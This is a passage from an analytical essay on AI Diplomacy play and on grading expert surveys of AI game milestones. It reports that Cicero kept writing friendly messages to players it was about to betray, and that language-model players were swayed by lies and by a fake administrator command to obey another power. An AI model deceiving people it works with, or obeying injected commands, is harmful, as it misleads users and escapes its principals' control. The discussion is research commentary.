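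These results show that Cicero was much better than the average player in this league, but not that it was better than the best players, since at least one regular finished above it. With so few games, either of them may have been lucky.

### Short turns, hidden names and an early finish

Five-minute turns give a person little time to think about the board and talk to six other players, but they are long enough for a computer. Mowshowitz expected Cicero to do worse, relative to humans, with longer turns. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues also describe longer negotiations as a harder test. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or got the position wrong, and they suspect that players in a hurry were less likely to notice. Its planning considered what a conversation meant for the current turn, but not how it might affect a relationship over several years of the game. This limitation matters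 more when people have time to form detailed alliances.

Cicero sent about 132 messages per game and received about 160, so it did not simply out-talk its opponents. Mowshowitz thinks the content and timing of its messages gave it an edge. People tend to send long messages to their allies and go quiet towards someone they are about to attack, while Cicero could keep writing detailed messages to a player it was about to betray.

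The site told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told them that a program was in their game, and they couldn't see one another's usernames. Brown, Dinan and colleagues hid Cicero's identity because some players in earlier experiments without messages had tried to work out which player was the program in order to attack it. Disclosure would therefore have made it hard to separate Cicero's skill from players' feelings about machines. No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone thought they were playing an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game.

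But secrecy also hid Cicero's weaknesses, as it had in AlphaStar's anonymous trial. Mowshowitz gives revenge as an example. Human players often spend the rest of the game trying to ruin someone who betrayed them, and fear of this deters betrayal. Cicero mostly didn't retaliate, but the same fear protected it while people thought it was human. In a recorded game against six copies of Cicero, one person got into serious trouble by treating the bots like people. He recovered partly by considering what a bot would do, and by betraying them without much fear of the consequences.

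The 1908 finish also suited Cicero. Eight game years is too short for many grudges and alliances to play out, and people often keep planning for later years that don't count toward the score. The league's regulars presumably knew the rule as well as Cicero did, so planning around it is a legitimate skill, but one specific to this format.

Cicero played whoever turned up in the league, and strong players have disagreed about how it would do against better opponents. Meta published videos featuring Andrew Goff, a former world champion, that present Cicero's patience, focus and honesty as strengths. Goff also co-wrote the *Science* paper, so his view of Cicero is no more independent than TLO's was of AlphaStar. Nobody entered Cicero in the world championships. Mowshowitz did not expect it to do well there with full-length turns, but he would not have been shocked if further work had fixed this.

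If the league's regulars count as experts, Cicero met the loose criterion by 13 October 2022, but it did not meet the strict one. The time limit and early finish made the league's games narrower than championship games, and Cicero never played a series against the best players in which they knew it was an AI.

### A test with informed players

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment without the secrecy. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them that a program would be playing. They ran 24 games with ten-minute turns. Each game had two to four humans, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. In total, humans held 69 seats and Cicero held 99.

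Each game had about four copies of Cicero, and a copy won 20 of the 24 games. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero's strategy is superhuman, and they mention that it beat top players. But if Cicero and the humans had been equally good, a copy would still have won about 14 games on average, and at least 20 about 1% of the time. So Cicero was very probably better than these players, but by less than if it had won 20 games with only one copy in each.

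The number of supply centres at the end of the game gives a fuller picture:

| Power | Humans, average centres | Cicero, average centres |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better than the human players with every power, but most of its advantage came from Austria and Turkey. The figures for individual powers are rough. For instance, only five of the human seats were England.

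These games are partial evidence against Kokotajlo's objection that Cicero could match people only while they didn't know about it, since these players knew and still lost. However, the humans were usually outnumbered, so they could not all unite against one bot, as six informed people could have done in the league. The experiment does not show how a single Cicero would do if every other player had identified it.

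It is also unclear how well people identified the bots. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to guess who was human and graded the guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of bots found. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and the researchers conclude that people could reliably spot Cicero. But if the score was calculated for the bots, a player who called everyone a bot would also have scored about 0.8, because roughly two-thirds of the other players were bots. The increase suggests that people were learning something, but "reliably" may be too strong.

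### Tactics and persuasion

Meta had presented Cicero mainly as an achievement in negotiation, writing that how a Diplomacy player talks can matter even more than how they move their pieces (Meta, 2022). Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to know whether Cicero won because of how it talked or how it moved.

The researchers first had Cicero play 180 games against itself, with only three of the seven copies able to send messages. In a third of the games those three sent normal messages, in another third only the parts of their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The best kind of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

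So Cicero barely needs to talk when it plays against copies of itself, because they plan in the same way and can often guess each other's moves. It might not win against people in silence or with random messages, because a person who gets no sensible answer from a neighbour will look for another ally.

The games with humans provide more direct evidence. Before each negotiation, players entered the orders they were planning to give, and the software recorded Cicero's plans too. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move but then ordered it. For example, if Germany planned to enter the North Sea, England suggested Sweden, and Germany went to Sweden, then England had persuaded Germany. A commitment counted as broken if a player agreed to make a move and then did not order it.

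| Sender | Recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were thus about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. About 8% of messages from each were attempts at persuasion, or roughly 180 from humans to other humans and 560 from Cicero to humans. The difference in success rates is too large to be due to chance, even if messages in the same game are somewhat dependent on each other.

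Its cause is less certain. The players knew a program was present and often suspected which players were bots, so they may have ignored advice from Cicero that they would have taken from a person. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from humans, although it broke its commitments less often than they did. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the secret league games. It was also hard to persuade, which may be a weakness in an ally but is useful against players trying to trick it.

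Players lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They admitted to 273 lies in messages to Cicero and 45 in messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages that humans sent, which exaggerates the difference, because most of those messages went to Cicero. Dividing by the messages sent to each group gives a rate of about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. Players may have lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

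The figures on broken commitments deserve less weight because software extracted the promises from informal chat, and only about half of the cases it flagged were correct. It did better on persuasion, at 81%, but it looked back only one message, so it missed agreements that players reached over a long conversation.

Judging from the recorded game, Mowshowitz had called Cicero "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy", while Wongkamjan and colleagues call its strategy superhuman. They are using different standards. Mowshowitz was comparing Cicero's moves with what he considered good play, and he also thought that humans were quite bad at tactics, especially with five minutes to think. Cicero could therefore make many mistakes and still beat people who made more. That is a reason to doubt that its advantage would survive against the best players with hours to plan.

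The evidence suggests that Cicero won mainly by choosing better moves. It used language well enough to cooperate and to avoid becoming an outcast, which no earlier program had managed in free conversation with people. Kokotajlo's forecast was therefore too pessimistic about expert-level results in fast games, but not clearly so about expert-level negotiation.

### General-purpose language models

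Since 2022, most of the work on Diplomacy has used language models, and nearly all the published games have been between programs. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose orders for one unit at a time, because the number of possible combinations for a whole army is enormous. It outperformed Cicero using 1.5% as much training data, but that result does not show how well it would play against people.

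Models with no Diplomacy training can also play the full game, including exchanging messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) gave them a text description of the board and a list of every legal order. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best. Depending on the model, between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones.

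This was an easy test because the opposition was weak and France is the easiest power to play. The results also depended heavily on the instructions. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with one that urged it to attack. Mistral-Small, another small model, ordered its units to stay where they were 59% of the time, and more aggressive prompts reduced this to 24%.

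Negotiation even seemed to make one strong model play worse. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a clear margin, but with messages the two were about equal. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 kept such good relations with its neighbours that it became reluctant to take their territory.

Language models also have weaknesses that human opponents would probably exploit. In another experiment, Turkey began as everyone's enemy and had one round of messages to improve its relations, while Mistral-Small controlled the other six powers. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator command to obey Turkey succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method and improved relations more than twice as much. Kokotajlo remembered a similar worry about Cicero, that people who knew it was an AI might talk it into giving up everything it had. Cicero is probably better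 protected because its planner can reject a bad move whatever the message says, a check that a language model picking its own orders lacks.

Softmax, an AI company, has built another Diplomacy environment in which Anthropic's model Claude plays all seven powers under different instructions. Players can attach formal pledges to their messages, such as a promise to stay out of a province, and the software marks any breach on the map. This makes betrayal much easier to measure than in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study, but again no humans play.

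None of these systems appears to have a published record against human players comparable to Cicero's. In April 2026, traders on the play-money prediction site Manifold put the chance that a general-purpose model will score above the human average over 40 games on webDiplomacy by 2028 at 56% (*Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*). Beating the average is a much lower standard than Cicero's result, but somebody would have to enter a model in the games.

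## How the survey forecasts were graded, and what repeat surveys showed

Poker and StarCraft are two of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey. In 2023 Levermore and Alexander each graded the whole list, and both thought the researchers surveyed had done well. But AI Impacts had asked a new group of researchers the same questions in 2022, and that group did much worse. Its median forecast for when an AI could win the World Series of Poker was 2027, eight years after Pluribus.

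### Ten milestones out of 32

Levermore calculated that the fixed-probability answers implied about nine milestones would be feasible by the end of 2021, five and a half years after the survey. He then looked for public successes up to February 2023, which allowed for the year of work in the survey's definition of "feasible", and judged that ten milestones had been met.

Levermore also calculated the researchers' Brier score, because a forecaster can get the total number of milestones right and still be wrong about which come first. The score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all 32 milestones, and lower is better.

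The researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would reach the poker milestone by the end of 2021. Levermore counted it as achieved, so the forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The researchers gave a 10% chance that AI could turn a short video of a scene into a realistic video from another angle. That also happened, so this forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

To keep things simple, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last of the three probabilities whose date had passed. StarCraft had a 50% date at five years and a 90% date at ten, so it counted as 50%. Milestones that had not even reached their 10% date counted as 10%. His published table then gives this breakdown:

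| Forecast for the end of 2021 | Milestones | Achieved | Not achieved | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and someone who picked at random among 10%, 50% and 90% would have averaged 0.36.

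The researchers beat both, but 0.21 is not impressive. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although 31% is the share that came true, which was known only afterwards. Half of the eight milestones the researchers rated at 50% or more came true, compared with a quarter of the rest. This suggests they had some idea of which tasks were nearer, but with so few milestones, luck could easily produce that gap. Levermore also reassigned the forecasts to milestones at random and got 0.31, but he did this only once. The average over all possible reassignments is 0.27.

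Levermore then tested whether the researchers should have given earlier or later dates. Making every milestone take 1.5 times as long raised the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and making every milestone come sooner by the same factor raised it to 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. The original dates had the best (lowest) score, which he took as a slight reason to trust them over forecasts more than 1.5 times longer or shorter.

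This reason is very slight. Applying his rounding rules to his published table gives 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the sooner ones, so the original dates score better by less than he reports. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, so changing that one verdict moves the average over 32 milestones by 0.025. One or two different verdicts could therefore erase the advantage, and Levermore had to make many debatable ones. His 90% confidence interval for the number of milestones achieved ran from 7 to 15.

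He also acknowledged that rounding down penalised the researchers for dates that fell just after his cut-off, and that he had no evidence that people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over fifty. He described the review as a quickly written blog post.

### The StarCraft verdict

StarCraft was one of the debatable cases because the milestone refers to "the best human Starcraft 2 players". Levermore first took this to mean professionals and counted the milestone as achieved. Alexander, who was doing his own grading, objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. Levermore agreed that "best" should probably mean the very best and changed his verdict in early March 2023.

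His score for the researchers rose from 0.19 to 0.21 in the same edit, but the phrase about StarCraft did not cause the rise. StarCraft counted as a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The whole increase came from another verdict that Levermore reversed at the same time, on whether AI could explain its moves in a computer game to a layman. The researchers' forecast for this counted as 10%. Levermore had marked it as not achieved, but Alexander pointed out that ChatGPT could explain chess moves. Levermore then played Scrabble with ChatGPT, found its explanations good and changed his mind. The reversal added 0.80 to the sum of squared errors, raising the score from 6.00 / 32 ≈ 0.19 to 6.80 / 32 ≈ 0.21.

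So we cannot use the Brier score to judge whether the researchers were right about StarCraft, but whether their median date was too early still depends on the clause about the best players.

### Games came more slowly than the rest

Levermore judged that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Seven of the milestones ask a program to play a game well. Drawing straight lines between the survey's three dates gives these chances for the end of 2021:

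| Milestone | Chance by the end of 2021 | Levermore's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 90% | Achieved |
| Angry Birds, better than the best players | 80% | Not achieved |
| StarCraft II | 54% | Not achieved |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 54% | Not achieved |
| Go, with no more practice games than a human | 26% | Not achieved |
| All Atari games, better than professional testers | 14% | Not achieved |
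| An unfamiliar game after ten minutes' play | 14% | Not achieved |

The forecast chances add up to an expected 3.3 games, but by Levermore's count AI had achieved only one. If the forecasts were right and the games independent, a result that low would happen about 4% of the time.

The Atari verdict is disputable, however. In 2020 DeepMind's program Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari test. Katja Grace, who led the survey, thought the milestone for all Atari games had more likely than not become feasible. Counting it would make two successes, and a result of two or fewer would happen about 22% of the time. Progress in games was probably slower than the researchers expected, but the survey does not firmly establish this.

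### Six misses in each direction

Alexander compared each median date with the year in which AI reached the milestone. The researchers had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six others, so he saw no overall bias. He also noted that by June 2023 only one milestone, Angry Birds, had passed its 90% date without being achieved.

This is a weak independent check, because Alexander and Levermore had compared their verdicts and agreed on nearly all of them. They differed on whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, which Alexander counted as achieved in 2023. Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do it, but it had come out too late for his review. Including it would have raised the Brier score in his review to 0.24.

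The even split also depends on when Alexander did the grading. All six milestones that came sooner than expected had a median date of 2026, and no milestone with that date could be graded late in mid-2023. Among those whose median date had already arrived, none was early. Poker and the history essay were on time, while StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry folding and several others were late. The researchers were therefore too optimistic about tasks they thought were close and too pessimistic about many they had put ten years away, and in 2023 these errors happened to balance.

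The forecast errors no longer balance in mathematics. The 2016 median forecasts were 2051 for AI matching the best students in the Putnam competition and 2066 for AI producing publishable theorems, and both now look decades too late.

### The same questions in 2022

The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August and used the 2016 wording. Like the 2016 survey, it went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML. About 740 people answered, including 45 who had also taken part in 2016. AI Impacts kept every old milestone on the list, even those it might have considered achieved.

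Alexander graded these answers too and found that nine milestones had come earlier than the new median dates. None could have come later yet, because the earliest median date was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. But eight of the nine had arrived before even the 10% date, which is hard to excuse. Across the whole list, the order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only 0.1 to 0.2 with what happened.

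The poker answer is the most embarrassing, since the researchers expected the milestone to take another five years and Alexander's judges considered it met in 2019. The researchers made similar mistakes about sorting images into new categories and writing simple Python code, both of which Alexander dates to 2021.

One defence is that these were trick questions. Most people probably don't expect a survey about the future to ask about something that has already been done, so they may decide that the question must mean something harder. A researcher who knew about Pluribus could reasonably have concluded that "win the World Series" meant surviving a live tournament with thousands of entrants. Still, a few respondents did give the right answer, which was zero years.

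Alexander tested this defence with ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey closed. His judges decided that it met five milestones that no earlier system had. Those tasks were still undone when the researchers answered, so the questions about them weren't trick questions. The median forecasts for the five were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

The test is good evidence that misleading questions were not the only problem. It is weaker evidence than five separate failures would be, because ChatGPT was responsible for all five, and anyone who did not foresee it would have missed them together. Alexander also chose these milestones because they had arrived so quickly, which guaranteed that the forecasts would look late. None of the five was a game, so we can't use the test to determine whether the poker respondents were unaware of Pluribus or had a stricter standard in mind.

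### A comfortable distance

Alexander suggests that one group of experts did well and a similar group did badly six years later because neither was really forecasting. He cites Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that predictions of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not impossible might similarly say "about six years" in any year. If AI then achieves the task in 2023, the answer given in 2016 looks accurate, while the same answer given in 2022 looks about five years too late.

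If people always say a milestone is the same number of years away, their predicted dates should have become six years later between the two surveys. If they were forecasting a fixed event and had learned nothing new, the dates should not have moved. Alexander found a median shift of three years across all the milestones, halfway between the two.

The games fit the hypothesis better. These are the medians for the seven game-playing milestones:

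| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Years away in 2016 | Years away in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 3 | 5 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| StarCraft II | 2021 | 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| Half of Atari games, 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | 2027 | 5 | 5 |
| Go, human number of games | 2024–25 | 2032 | 8.5 | 10 |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 10 | 5 |
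| Unfamiliar game, ten minutes' play | 2026 | 2032 | 10 | 10 |

Alexander's table lists StarCraft as 2020 in the first survey, but the median forecast was five years from 2016, or 2021. The median shift for these games is six years, but individual games vary a lot. The expected wait for StarCraft fell from five years to three, presumably in part because of AlphaStar. The expected wait for poker grew after a program had beaten the professionals.

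A forecaster could predict the same wait in 2016 and 2022 and be right both times. Suppose a milestone has a 13% chance of being reached in any given year, perhaps because it depends on whether a lab takes an interest. The median wait is then about five years, and it is still about five years if nothing has happened six years later. This reasoning can justify the repeated forecasts for StarCraft and Go, but not for poker, where the wait should have dropped to zero unless the respondents were using a stricter standard.

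Many respondents may well have been guessing. In 2016, the survey asked about human-level AI in two ways that should have had nearly the same answer, but the median dates were 2061 and 2138. When the survey ran again in 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, and respondents had probably thought even less about when AI would master a particular game, such as Angry Birds.

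### Later surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, with about 250 estimates for each task. ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, and the dates for 21 of the 32 old milestones moved earlier. The average change was one year.

Forecasts for the games showed little of this change. Among respondents who answered in years, none of the changes for the seven games was statistically significant, and the expected wait for StarCraft, if anything, became slightly longer. Angry Birds had the third-earliest median of all the tasks. Poker had the fifth, but the typical respondent still placed it in the future, four years after Pluribus. StarCraft came later, followed by the Atari milestones, the unfamiliar game and Go.

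Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 answers and found that the dates for 15 had moved later. The constant-distance hypothesis predicts this, but the dates for tasks that nobody has achieved should move later under almost any hypothesis.

Small changes between surveys are hard to interpret because the published dates depend partly on how the analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to the respondents' answers and combining them requires judgement. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, refitted the 2016 poker answers in two ways and got medians more than a year apart, so a one-year shift between two surveys could come from the analysis alone.

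Another survey took place in 2024, but its results do not appear to have come out. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for recent results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon".

### Angry Birds and the effect of effort

In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. In 2016, survey respondents forecast when AI would play new levels better than the best humans. The median forecast was four years, a year sooner than for StarCraft, and the 90% date was mid-2022. Alexander reported in June 2023, about a year after the 90% date, that humans were still ahead, even though the game looks much easier for AI than StarCraft. It has no opponent and nothing like StarCraft's hidden armies, and every shot produces a clear result to learn from.

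Levermore thought the Angry Birds milestone was still unmet mainly because no leading lab had seriously tried. The game had an annual AI competition, which the survey question mentioned, but no project on the scale of AlphaStar. He considered four unmet milestones, including Angry Birds and laundry folding, and guessed there was a 40–50% chance that labs would have achieved two of them by early 2023 if they had started a year earlier. By his own account, he spent less than fifteen minutes on this estimate. The competition is some evidence against him, because its entrants had worked on the problem for years without overtaking the best players. But small teams had also worked on StarCraft for years before DeepMind did, and their bots were mediocre.

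If Levermore is right, the Angry Birds forecast may have been correct. The survey asked only what would be feasible, so a lack of interest doesn't count against the forecast, even if it looks wrong to anyone who counts public successes.

A list of famous victories has the opposite bias. Suppose ten games each have a median forecast of five years. Five turn out to be feasible after three years and five after eight, so the forecasts are not biased overall. Labs run small experiments on all ten, then fund four of the easier games, where the experiments are going well. Three years later there are four celebrated wins, each two years ahead of the forecast. Someone who looked only at those wins would conclude that the forecasters were too pessimistic, when they had only been unable to tell which games would be easier.

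Something like this probably happened with the games that labs took up. DeepMind and Blizzard announced their StarCraft project in November 2016, four months after the survey closed, so respondents had to predict a date without knowing how much effort labs would put into the game. Labs have little reason to publish accounts of games they tried briefly and dropped, and other people rarely write them.

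Effort also affects how far a program gets after its first win. Beating a professional brings most of the publicity, and going on to beat every champion at the full game is expensive. DeepMind stopped after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, OpenAI retired its Dota bots while they were limited to 17 heroes, and Brown and Sandholm left poker without entering a tournament. These choices tend to make forecasts look too late under the loose criterion and too early under the strict one.

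Levermore recommends that future surveys ask what will have happened by a certain date instead of what will be feasible, which would make the answers much easier to grade. But respondents would then have to predict which games labs will choose as well as how hard the games are, and expertise in machine learning may not help much in predicting the labs' choices.
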